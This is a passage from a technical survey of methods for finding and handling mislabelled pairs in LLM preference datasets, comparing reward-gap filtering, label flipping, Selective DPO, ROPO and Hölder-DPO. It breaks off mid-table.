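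Style is harder to separate from quality. The main scorer in *Alignment Data Map* gives higher scores to answers that resemble GPT-4o's. That is a reasonable test for a factual question with one short answer. But for the bean recipe, it would favor the poem closer to GPT-4o's, and if a person chose the other poem, their choice would look like a possible label error.

### What a second model adds

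An auditor may want to confirm a suspicious label with another scorer. How much this helps depends on whether the two scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels and each scorer reverses 10% of the pairs to which it gives large gaps. Ignoring the remaining Bradley–Terry noise, the chance that a label is flipped when both scorers contradict it is:

| Overlap between the scorers' mistakes | Chance that the label is flipped |
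|---|---|
| Independent | 90% |
| Half in common | 65% |
| All in common | 50% |

If the two scorers make exactly the same mistakes, the second adds nothing to the 50% from one scorer alone. Shared mistakes are likely, because developers often train reward models on the same public datasets and many models favour long or fluent answers. Wang and colleagues averaged ten reward models and compared the result with GPT-4's judgements, but averaging cancels only the errors that the models don't share. An auditor can't use the agreement rate to measure how many mistakes two models share, because models with the same bias also agree often.

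Djuhera and colleagues checked their audit by scoring TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork. Its histograms of reward gaps had similar shapes to those from the first model, FsfairX, which they took as support for FsfairX. But similar histograms don't show that the two models contradicted the same labels. Skywork also produced more strongly negative gaps, so the number of pairs in the wrong-direction tail depends on the scorer. This may be partly because the models use different scales. Explicit and implicit gaps for the same pair can also disagree.

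An audit with a reward model can show how often the model contradicts the labels and which pairs should be rechecked. With several annotators per pair, it can also show which preferences people share. Someone has to reread the pairs to find out how many labels are errors, ideally without seeing the original label or the gap. The sample should include pairs from outside the tail, because reviewers will reverse some ordinary labels too. If they reversed 60% of the labels in the tail and 30% elsewhere, much of the 60% could be ordinary disagreement. Neither Djuhera and colleagues nor *Alignment Data Map* reports such a review. For factual questions, a reliable reference answer can show whether a label is wrong, as it did for LaVern Baker, but no such answer exists for the necklace.

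## Retraining on slices of the data and flipping suspect labels

Researchers can also test suspect labels without rereading them, by measuring how they affect training. They train a model on the pairs with the lowest gaps, or swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs, and see whether the model gets better or worse. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest-gap labels in Anthropic HH and got better reward models. They concluded that many of the labels had been wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, flipped the hardest 40% of labels in a small curated dataset and saw no improvement. They concluded that most hard pairs are labelled correctly but are too difficult for the model.

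### Ten reward models and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on 90% of Anthropic HH. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and differed only in the order of the training data. They then averaged the ten reward gaps for each training pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, including the one in which the annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to actual study advice.

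The models had trained on the pairs they scored, so some wrong labels may have ended up with positive gaps. This probably didn't happen often, because training lasted one epoch, during which accuracy rose almost equally on the training pairs and on pairs outside the training set.

Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by average gap into 20 groups and found that the spread between the ten models was small in the middle groups and larger at both ends. They suggest that the larger spread reflects disagreement about strong preferences and serious errors. A difference in scale would also produce this pattern, since a model whose gaps are all 10% larger than another's differs from it most where the gaps are large. In their examples, the spread is a similar share of the average gap at both ends, 13% at −5.86 and 11% at +9.16. At −5.86, zero is almost eight standard deviations away, so the models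 agree on which response is better.

As an outside check, they had GPT-4 relabel the remaining 10% of the dataset, which none of the ten models had trained on. They sorted these pairs by gap into groups of 500 and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label.

| Group of 500 pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the label |
|---|---|
| Lowest gaps | 16.4% |
| Gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest gaps | 95.6% |

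The first row is some of the best evidence that the wrong-direction tail of Anthropic HH is full of bad labels, because the scoring was held-out and a model outside the ensemble checked the labels. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of this validation set, so the figure applies to the far tail, not to the whole quarter of pairs with negative gaps.

GPT-4 can also reject a label that isn't an error. In the earlier example with a perfect scorer and a 10% flip rate, a perfect judge would reject every label in the lowest 3%, but only about 73% of those labels were accidental flips. For the rest, the annotator had preferred the lower-scoring response. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' biases.

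Near zero, GPT-4 does little better than chance, which is expected if these pairs are close calls. Repeated verdicts can help distinguish a close call from a firm disagreement, which a single verdict can't do. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) sampled GPT-4's label four times for pairs in the same dataset to find the ambiguous ones.

### What each tenth of the data teaches

Wang and colleagues next divided the training pairs into ten equal slices by average gap and trained a reward model from scratch on each.

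| Slice, from the lowest gaps up | Accuracy on the validation labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than chance |
| 20–40% | About 50% |
| 40–90% | Well above chance |
| Highest 10% | Above chance, but not the best |

They call the lowest two slices incorrect data, the next two ambiguous and the rest normal. When they flipped the labels in the lowest two slices and retrained on them, accuracy improved, which they took as further evidence that the original labels were wrong.

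The result rules out random scorer errors on correctly labelled pairs as the source of most of the negative gaps. If they were the source, a model trained on the slice would have learned something useful, and flipping the labels would have made the model worse.

Retraining on slices and flipping labels can't separate label errors from honest disagreement, because the slices were chosen by the ensemble's reward gap. Even if no annotator ever misclicked and every negative gap came from a person who sincerely preferred the lower-scoring response, all the labels in the lowest slice would still contradict the reward that the other pairs support. A model trained only on that slice would learn the reward backwards and do worse than chance on ordinary pairs. Flipping the slice would make every label in it agree with the ensemble, so a new model could learn to copy the ensemble and would do well.

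### Flipping labels in the full dataset

Flipping the suspect labels and training on the full dataset is a more demanding test, because the model can learn most of what it needs from the other pairs. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary training with four alternatives: flipping the suspect labels, adding a margin to every pair, doing both, and combining the margin with label smoothing on pairs with negative gaps. They measured accuracy on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two agreed.

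On the original human labels, ordinary training and the margin alone did better than the three methods that changed or softened labels. On the other two sets of labels, those three methods did better overall and were stable, while the accuracy of the first two swung widely during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training had overfitted to the noise.

Random noise can't explain ordinary training's lead on the human labels. As long as annotators mislabel fewer than half of the pairs, random errors lower every good model's score but leave the ranking unchanged, and a model can't learn in training which validation labels will be wrong. The ordinarily trained model must have learned a systematic pattern in the annotators' choices that flipping suspect labels removed. That pattern could be a repeated mistake, such as trusting web addresses that don't work, or a real preference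 that GPT-4 doesn't share.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, removing the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to make weaknesses in the reward easier to see. The language model's drift grew steadily with the three reward models trained with suspect labels changed or softened, but it accelerated and fluctuated late in training with the ordinary and margin-only reward models. This supports the cleaning methods, although stable training doesn't guarantee better responses.

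GPT-4 Turbo then compared responses to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 hostile ones. All four alternatives clearly beat ordinary training on the hostile prompts, with a smaller improvement on the ordinary ones. The margin-only version changed no labels, so flipping can't be the only reason for the improvement. Wang and colleagues describe their evaluation as incomplete and not very rigorous.

### Smoothing the strongest pairs

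When a reward model was trained only on the 10% of pairs with the highest reward gaps, its training loss quickly fell to almost zero, but its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think it had learned surface patterns. Perhaps most of the chosen responses in these pairs are refusals, like the one to the request for a singer's address. A model could then get nearly all of the pairs right by rewarding the word "No".

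Label smoothing helped. With a smoothing rate of $\varepsilon$, the loss on a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(M) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-M),$$

and its derivative with respect to the gap is $\sigma(M)-(1-\varepsilon)$. The derivative is zero at $M=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 for a rate of 10%. Ordinary training keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap, however large it already is. With smoothing, any gap above 2.2 raises the loss, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating a simple cue.

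The same formula suggests that light smoothing gives little protection against a label error. At a gap of −6, a smoothing rate of 10% reduces a wrong label's pull on the model only from 0.998 to 0.898. Wang and colleagues report that smoothing and flipping both reduced the harm on the lowest tenth of the data. On the slice from 30% to 40%, where the responses hardly differ, smoothing did almost nothing and a margin helped slightly.

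Their adaptive margin is $\hat\mu$, the ensemble's average gap for the pair, and the new model's gap $M$ should exceed it. Their printed formula subtracts $\hat\mu$ outside the logarithm, where it would not affect the gradient, so they presumably trained with $\sigma(M-\hat\mu)$, as in the earlier work they cite. On the highest tenth, the margin alone helped only a little, smoothing helped more, and the two together worked best.

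If smoothing applies to $M-\hat\mu$, the combined loss is lowest at

$$M = \hat\mu + \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the address pair, whose average gap is 9.16, that is about 11.4 at a smoothing rate of 10%. The new model then mostly learns to reproduce the ensemble's scores. This may teach it more than a label alone would, because the scores also indicate how much better one response is than the other.

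Training on the highest slice alone produced a much better reward model than training on the lowest four slices did, so the highest slice does contain useful information. Its pairs may still be redundant when the other 90% of the data is present, as the two-tailed reading suggests, but training on one slice alone can't show that.

### How Selective DPO ranks pairs

Gao and colleagues rank pairs by how hard a model finds them and discard the hardest. Their method, Selective DPO, uses held-out scoring:

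1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half with DPO, and have it score the half it hasn't seen.
3. Repeat with two new random splits, for six models in total.
4. Average the three held-out losses of each pair, and train the final model on the pairs with the lowest averages, from easy to hard.

The loss on a held-out pair is $-\log\sigma(M)$, where $M$ is the implicit gap. It falls steadily as the gap rises, from 2.13 at −2 to 0.69 at 0 and 0.13 at +2. For a single model, ranking pairs from hardest to easiest is therefore the same as ranking them from lowest gap to highest. Averaging the loss over three models changes the order a little, because disagreement between the models also makes a pair count as harder. A pair with gaps of −2, 0 and +2 has an average loss of 0.98, while one with three gaps of zero has 0.69.

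Gao and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.01, which tends to keep the implicit gaps small, so a pair with a gap slightly below zero can still be among the hardest in the dataset.

Four models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order across 40 runs with different training subsets. For each model, a pair's held-out loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the training step at which the model learned the pair. This stable ranking doesn't show why a pair is hard, because models should consistently find mislabelled pairs hard too.

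### Removing the hardest pairs

On UltraFeedback and on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a curated dataset of about 7,000 pairs, all four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters performed best when trained without the hardest pairs. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as training from easy to hard, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. On UltraFeedback, including the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%, as judged by ArmoRM.

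Gao and colleagues then compared several methods on UltraFeedback. Selective DPO kept the easier half of the data. The flipping method swapped the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong, and the smoothing method treated every label as having a 60% chance of being right. The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1%, 12.5% | 18.2%, 15.5% |
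| DPO with flipped labels | 15.4%, 13.1% | 19.1%, 15.9% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 15.2%, 12.7% | 17.7%, 14.8% |
| Selective DPO | 27.1%, 28.9% | 24.9%, 25.3% |

The changes from flipping and smoothing are all too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement from Selective DPO is far larger, but some of it may have other causes. The DPO results come from an earlier paper rather than a matched run. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer responses, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and for both models the raw win rate rises more than the length-controlled one.

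Removing hard pairs can also weaken a model's skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to the many discarded pairs that involve mathematics and to the model often finding the right answer but not giving it in the required format. For the other three models, the drop from DPO to Selective DPO ranged from less than 1 point to 6 points.

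### Why flipping the hardest 40% did not help

Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the harm by sorting Argilla-dpo-mix-7k by held-out loss, flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs, and training Mistral-7B from easy to hard. Performance still fell when training reached the hard pairs. Neither changing the learning rate nor mixing random pairs into every batch prevented the drop. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause.

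The test suggests that most of those labels were right, but it is much weaker evidence about the extreme tail because the slice was so large. If 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and the scorer puts all of them in the hardest 40%, three-quarters of the labels in that slice are still correct. Flipping the slice would correct 10% of the dataset's labels and make another 30% wrong, so the error rate would rise from 10% to 30%. Flipping 40% of a dataset can reduce errors only if more than a fifth of all its labels are wrong, which is unlikely in a dataset selected for quality. In the example, removing the slice would eliminate every error but also discard many correctly labeled pairs.

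Many of the flipped labels may not have contradicted the scorer. A scorer that agrees with 70% of held-out labels gives a negative gap to only 30% of the pairs. A quarter of the hardest 40% would then have positive gaps, and flipping their labels would go against both the annotator and the scorer.

The examples that Gao and colleagues give from the same dataset fit this account. Around the 60% mark, where performance begins to decline, the labels look right but the tasks are difficult. One prompt asks for the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number, and the chosen response gives it correctly, so flipping that pair would teach the model to prefer the wrong sum. Another prompt asks for a translation from Japanese into Filipino.

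Two of the three pairs that Gao and colleagues print from the very end of the ranking are probably mislabelled, as they say. In one, the user asks only for punctuation in a short phrase. The rejected response adds it, while the chosen one adds an unrequested description of the Alaskan coast. In the other, the user asks a multiple-choice question about World Cup tickets. The rejected response is "Yes", while the chosen one discusses passports without picking an option. Both studies therefore find bad labels at the far end of the wrong-direction tail, though three examples are a very small sample. Gao and colleagues don't report flipping only the hardest 5% or 10%.

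In all three printed examples of the easiest pairs, the rejected response is written in a childish, excited style. The chosen World Cup response has a similar style, so it probably scored badly partly because the models had learned to expect that style in rejected responses. Here the style coincides with a worse answer, but on a prompt that called for playful writing, it could make a correct label look wrong.

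### Larger models can use more of the data

If hard pairs exceed a model's abilities, a larger model should be able to use more of them. Gao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, ordered from easy to hard, and fitted a curve to the win rate during training. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion.

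This is good evidence that the pairs between roughly 64% and 81% are mostly usable and not mislabelled. Training a larger model on a dataset doesn't remove its errors, so a filter tuned for a small model will discard many correct pairs.

But each model size also had its own ranking, and larger models are probably better scorers. A better scorer places more of the wrong labels near the end of the ranking, so training can go on longer before it reaches them. The best share would then rise with model size even if wrong labels caused all the harm. A 7-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse with a ranking from 3-billion-parameter models than with its own, which both explanations predict. Training all three sizes on one shared ranking would help distinguish between the explanations.

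### How the two results fit together

The two flipping experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Anthropic HH, about 170,000 pairs labelled by crowd workers | About 7,000 pairs selected for quality |
| Scorers | Ten reward models, each trained on about 150,000 pairs | Six DPO models, each trained on about 3,500 pairs |
| Had the scorer trained on the pair? | Yes | No |
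| Labels flipped | Lowest tenth and second-lowest tenth | Hardest 40% |
| Model trained on the result | Reward model | Language model |
| Measure | Accuracy on validation labels | Win rate with ArmoRM as judge |

The size of the slice alone could explain the opposite results, as the calculation above shows. The dataset also matters, because curation removes label errors, so a larger share of the remaining negative gaps comes from hard pairs and scorer mistakes.

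Held-out scoring avoids one bias but trains each scorer on only half of the 7,000 pairs, which is very little data. By the earlier formula, if 5% of labels are wrong and the scorer ranks 20% of pairs in the wrong order, only about 17% of the labels it contradicts are errors. Wang and colleagues trained each of their in-sample scorers on about 40 times as many pairs, and after a single epoch the scorers had probably memorised few wrong labels.

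Implicit and explicit gaps also identify different pairs. Gao and colleagues compared held-out loss with ArmoRM's reward gaps and with differences in GPT-4's ratings. Harder pairs tended to have more negative gaps by both measures, but the distributions for easy, medium and hard pairs overlapped heavily. Many pairs that a small DPO model gets wrong must therefore have labels that match a strong reward model's ranking.

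Whether to flip or remove a suspect pair also depends on what the data will train. A reward model is trained only to predict which response is better, so it can learn from two poor responses if the label is right. DPO also uses the chosen response as an example of what to write. If both responses are poor, flipping the label replaces one bad example with another, while removing the pair avoids training on either.

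### Later reruns

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, came closest to repeating the experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets and averaged the models' reward gaps for each pair. They then removed or flipped the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the lowest averages, and reported the share that worked best. They trained Llama-3-8B on the resulting data, first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

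They also tested a committee of six public reward models, an approach from *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024). A label is suspect when most of the models score the rejected response above the chosen one. The table gives the average reward of the trained model's responses, and the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Lowest gaps removed | Lowest gaps flipped | Committee, removed | Committee, flipped |
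|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 6.33 | 5.25 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.13 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 5.21 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

On Anthropic HH, flipping the lowest-gap labels made the model clearly worse, even with the best of four slice sizes, which included the lowest 10% and 20%. The dataset and scoring method were almost the same as in the original study. The most obvious remaining difference is that Yeh and Li judged a language model's responses after imitation and DPO, while Wang and colleagues mainly judged the accuracy of a reward model. The benefit of flipping therefore may not carry over from one kind of training to the other.

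Removing the lowest-gap pairs from Anthropic HH raised the score from 6.00 to 6.33 at best. Removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% gave 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, an average gain of about 0.12, and the results vary so irregularly that chance could account for much of it. On UltraFeedback, removing any of these shares lowered the score, and removing more pairs lowered it further. Yeh and Li put the best share at 20% to 30%, but their UltraFeedback figures don't support this. They also report that models trained on the cleaned data won or tied most comparisons with models trained on the uncleaned data. But two equally good models would each win or tie more than half the time, so a rate slightly above 50% isn't evidence of improvement.

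The committee did much better. On Anthropic HH, even flipping the labels it rejected raised the model's score from 6.00 to 7.01, which suggests that flipping can work with DPO if the scorer is good enough and the dataset noisy enough. Some of this gain may reflect similarities between the committee's reward models and the seventh reward model that supplied the final score. On the other three datasets, flipping lowered the score, by half on PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of those three, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, were labelled by people, so human labels alone don't make flipping worthwhile.

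Yeh and Li tested five ways of finding suspect labels on the four datasets, comparing removal of the suspect pairs with flipping their labels. Removal gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. To find out why, they read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the committee had rejected and 50 that it had kept. Many of the rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented. Some of the rejected pairs had correct labels, which flipping would have made wrong.

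Selective DPO has had more mixed results in later tests. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table again gives length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and dataset | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4%, 16.8% | 8.9%, 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1%, 4.7% | 3.9%, 5.5% |
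| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4%, 3.6% | 3.1%, 5.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | 2.9%, 12.2% | 3.6%, 5.2% |

The length-controlled differences are all about 1 point or less, so the rerun doesn't reproduce the large gains that Gao and colleagues reported. In the first row, the raw win rate nearly doubles while the length-controlled rate falls slightly, as it would if the model had mainly learned to write longer responses. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO's length-controlled win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO. A difference that large looks more like a failed training run than an effect of which pairs were removed.

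Pang and colleagues keep hard pairs but train the model to imitate the chosen response and ignore the rejected one. This raised the length-controlled win rate in the first row's setting to 14.4%. Their hard pairs are those with the smallest rating differences, which are never negative, so the result applies to pairs with similar ratings and not to the wrong-direction tail. Others have adopted the idea of dropping hard pairs without testing the original ranking. *Learning More from Less* (2026), for example, drops pairs of charts that look too similar.

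None of these reruns measures how many of the removed or flipped labels were wrong. Yeh and Li point out that without verified labels they can't calculate how many errors a method catches or how many correct labels it rejects.

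## Detecting label errors that were planted on purpose

Yeh and Li couldn't count the errors their filters caught because nobody knew which labels in their datasets were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors themselves. They swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random 10% to 40% of the pairs, record the swaps, and check which pairs a method flags. They can then calculate precision, the share of flagged pairs that they had swapped, and recall, the share of swapped pairs that the method flagged.

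ROPO and Hölder-DPO both detect planted label errors well by flagging the pairs with the most negative reward gaps. But random flips are easier to find than the mistakes annotators make.

### What planted errors leave out

Planted errors give a fair test of a detector only when the original labels are very clean, because the record of flipped labels omits existing errors and counts accidental corrections as errors. Suppose 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and a researcher flips a random 20% of all labels. The flips make 16% of the labels wrong and correct another 4%, while 16% were already wrong and stay wrong. A perfect detector would flag 32% of the pairs, but only half of those would be on the record. Measured against the record, its precision would be 50% and its recall 80%.

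Random flips also have no pattern. A model can learn a consistent mistake, such as trusting web addresses that don't work, but it has to memorise random flips one at a time, so most keep a negative gap if training is short.

### Noise rates and the first corrections

Early studies measured how much damage flipped labels do. According to Liang and colleagues, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that a 10% increase in the noise rate can lower DPO's win rate by 30%, and that filtering with a separate reward model did little against random flips. In Liang and colleagues' own experiments, DPO lost between 1.5 and 14.4 points when 20% of the labels were flipped, so the damage depends heavily on the model and the data. They also put the usual noise rate in preference data at 20% to 40%, but they count ambiguous preferences as noise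 as well as incorrect ones.

Flipping labels also shrinks the reward gaps. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proves that reward models have the same limit on gap size that Liang and colleagues found for DPO. The largest possible gap is 1.4 when 20% of labels are flipped and 0.4 when 40% are. A fixed cut-off of −5 would then find nothing, so a detector has to rank the pairs instead.

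Conservative DPO and robust DPO were early attempts to correct for flips. Both use an assumed flip rate $c$. Conservative DPO is label smoothing applied to the DPO loss. Robust DPO uses

$$\frac{(1-c)\,\ell(M) - c\,\ell(-M)}{1-2c}, \qquad \ell(M) = -\log\sigma(M).$$

If $c$ equals the true flip rate, this equals the ordinary loss on clean labels on average, but not for each pair. At $c=0.1$, a flipped pair with a very negative gap has a gradient weight of about 1.13, slightly more than under DPO, and the method relies on correct pairs to cancel its effect. Neither method is designed to identify the flipped pairs.

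### ROPO's loss and filter

ROPO adds a second term to the DPO loss, $\ell_{\text{reg}} = \sigma(-M)$. Its gradient weight is $\sigma(M)\sigma(-M)$, which is largest at a gap of zero and fades towards both tails. The full loss has the weight

$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-M)\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(M)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second term dominates. With the usual value of 14, the weight is about 1 at a gap of zero and 0.27 at −5. It never falls below 0.25 on the negative side, because the DPO term keeps pulling.

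After each round of training, ROPO drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and continues with the rest. As in Selective DPO, these are the pairs with the lowest implicit gaps. For any given model, a filter based on the DPO loss would rank the pairs in the same order, so ROPO can find more flips only because its loss trains a different model.

To keep the prompts of discarded pairs, ROPO has the model write several new responses to each prompt. It pairs these with the two original responses and always labels the original one as chosen, without checking that it is better. It then adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss, which favours pairs from the right-direction tail because the largest gap gives the lowest loss.

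Liang and colleagues tested detection with Llama-2-7B on TL;DR. Planted flips made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. They don't state the flip rate for this test, but 20% is more likely than 40%, because at 40% DPO would have done worse than picking pairs at random. At 20%, ROPO's highest-loss fifth would also contain 60% of all the planted flips. In the earlier example with a perfect scorer and gaps with a standard deviation of 2, removing the lowest fifth of pairs would give almost the same precision. Some of the other 40% of pairs in ROPO's highest-loss fifth may be errors the original annotators made.

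DPO separated the two groups less well after a second epoch than after the first, as we'd expect if the model was memorising the flipped labels.

The table gives win rates with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of an older OpenAI model on UltraFeedback and with the dataset's chosen summaries on TL;DR.

| Method | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR |
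|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6%, 86.2%, 82.7% | 56.8%, 42.4%, 35.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3%, 63.6%, 58.9% | 52.2%, 47.4%, 43.0% |
| Robust DPO | 87.0%, 84.5%, 83.2% | 54.8%, 49.0%, 46.0% |
| ROPO | 91.1%, 88.6%, 87.7% | 78.8%, 78.0%, 79.2% |

ROPO's performance on TL;DR barely declines when labels are flipped. Even with no flipped labels, ROPO leads DPO there by 22 points, and Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to noise already in the data. But ROPO also trains on newly written responses, so noise may not explain the whole lead.

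The ablation in the ROPO paper doesn't support its claim that the filter is the most effective part of the method. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding the filter raised it to 88.1%, and then adding the new responses lowered it to 87.7%. The new loss contributed about twice as much as the filter, whose gain is close to the uncertainty of the test.

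### Why distant pairs keep their influence in DPO

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, ask how far a small share of flipped pairs moves the fitted model. Let $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$ be the best parameters when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is flipped. At the optimum, the average gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives

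$$\left.\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{flipped}}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell\big],$$

where $H$ is the average curvature of the loss on clean data. Statisticians call the size of this derivative the influence function. The curvature doesn't depend on the flipped pairs, so their influence depends on their gradients under the clean model.

DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-M)$, which approaches 1 as the gap $M$ becomes very negative, so the influence of an obvious error levels off at its maximum. Conservative DPO lowers the maximum weight to $1-c$, and robust DPO raises it to $(1-c)/(1-2c)$.

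An estimator is redescending if an observation's influence falls back to zero as it becomes more extreme. Hölder-DPO has this property because it multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(M)^\gamma$, which vanishes at very negative gaps. The parameter $\gamma$, which is 2 by default, controls how quickly the influence fades. The factor comes from replacing the divergence that DPO implicitly minimises with one that is less sensitive to outliers. In practice, the loss is

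$$\mathcal{L} = -(1+\gamma)\,\overline{\sigma(M)^{\gamma}} + \gamma\,\overline{\sigma(M)^{1+\gamma}},$$

where the bars denote averages over the pairs. Differentiating it gives a weight of $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(M)^\gamma\,\sigma(-M)^2$. The second factor of $\sigma(-M)$ appears because Fujisawa and colleagues approximate an integral with an average over the training pairs. At $\gamma=2$, the weight is $6\,[\sigma(M)\sigma(-M)]^2$, which is the same for gaps of −5 and +5. So the default version damps both tails equally, as β-DPO's filter does, although its theory concerns only the negative one.

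The table compares the weights, with each method's weight at a gap of zero set to 1. It uses $c=0.1$, $\alpha=14$ and $\gamma=2$.

| Method | −5 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | 2.23 | 2.13 | 1 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Robust DPO | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| ROPO | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.0007 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0007 |

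Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier DPO variant is redescending, but their proof for Dr. DPO seems to contain a slip. Dr. DPO, a 2024 method from the β-DPO team, multiplies each pair's gradient by $\sigma(M)^{1/\beta'}$ and divides by the average of that quantity over the data. The proof averages over the flipped pairs alone, so the average shrinks along with the multiplier and cancels its effect. If the average covers the whole dataset, as in the method, the influence of an extreme flip fades to zero. With $\beta'=1$, Dr. DPO's gradient has the same direction as the gradient of ROPO's extra term.

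### What a fading loss does to minority preferences

Fading influence protects a model from obvious errors, but it also changes what the model learns from pairs that divide annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response and 40% another. Under DPO, the two groups' pulls balance at a gap of 0.4, which reflects the actual split. Under Hölder-DPO with $\gamma=2$, a pair has the same weight whether its gap is $+M$ or $-M$, so the majority's pull is always one and a half times the minority's, and training keeps widening the gap. Liang and colleagues prove the equivalent result for $\ell_{\text{reg}}$, under which the best model predicts the majority preference with certainty, however narrow the majority.

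With enough training, the labels of the 40% would end up in the wrong-direction tail, even though every annotator chose sincerely. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of robustness treats the majority view as the truth and deviations from it as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content but inappropriate for matters of opinion.

A hard pair with a correct label can have the same problem. If the model starts out strongly preferring the wrong answer to a sum, the loss does little to change that preference.

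### How Hölder-DPO estimates the share of errors

If the loss ignores flipped pairs, the model in effect fits only the clean fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues multiply the model's probabilities by an extra scale factor $\xi$ and solve for the value that fits best, which should be close to $1-\varepsilon$. Writing $p=\sigma(M)$ for the probability the trained model gives to each recorded label, their estimate simplifies to

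$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{1+\gamma}}}.$$

If the model gives clean labels a probability of 1 and flipped labels a probability of 0, all three averages equal $1-\varepsilon$, and the estimate is exact. The method then flags the estimated share of pairs with the lowest $p$, which are again the pairs with the lowest gaps.

The estimate assumes that $p^\gamma$ is close to zero on flipped pairs. With $\gamma=2$, that holds at a gap of −3, where $p^2$ is 0.002, but not at −0.5, where it is 0.14. The method therefore assumes that label errors are in the wrong-direction tail.

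The formula also responds to any variation in $p$, whatever the cause. Its estimate is zero only when every pair has the same probability, as at the start of training, and grows as the probabilities spread out. If we remove the accidental flips from the earlier example with a perfect scorer, the formula still estimates that 16% of labels are errors. If the loss then pushes every preference to certainty, the estimate rises to 22%, the share of choices in which annotators picked the slightly or clearly worse response.

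### Detection figures on planted flips

In the cleanest test, Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT2-large, a small 2019 language model, continue the openings of IMDb film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier to label which of two continuations was more positive. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, selected 10,000 of them for training, and flipped 10% to 40% of those labels.

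The estimated share of flipped labels was accurate when up to 20% were flipped, then levelled off at higher rates. The table gives results with 40% of labels flipped. Fujisawa and colleagues don't report recall, but it can be calculated from the precision and the number of flagged pairs.

| $\gamma$ | Estimated share of flips | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
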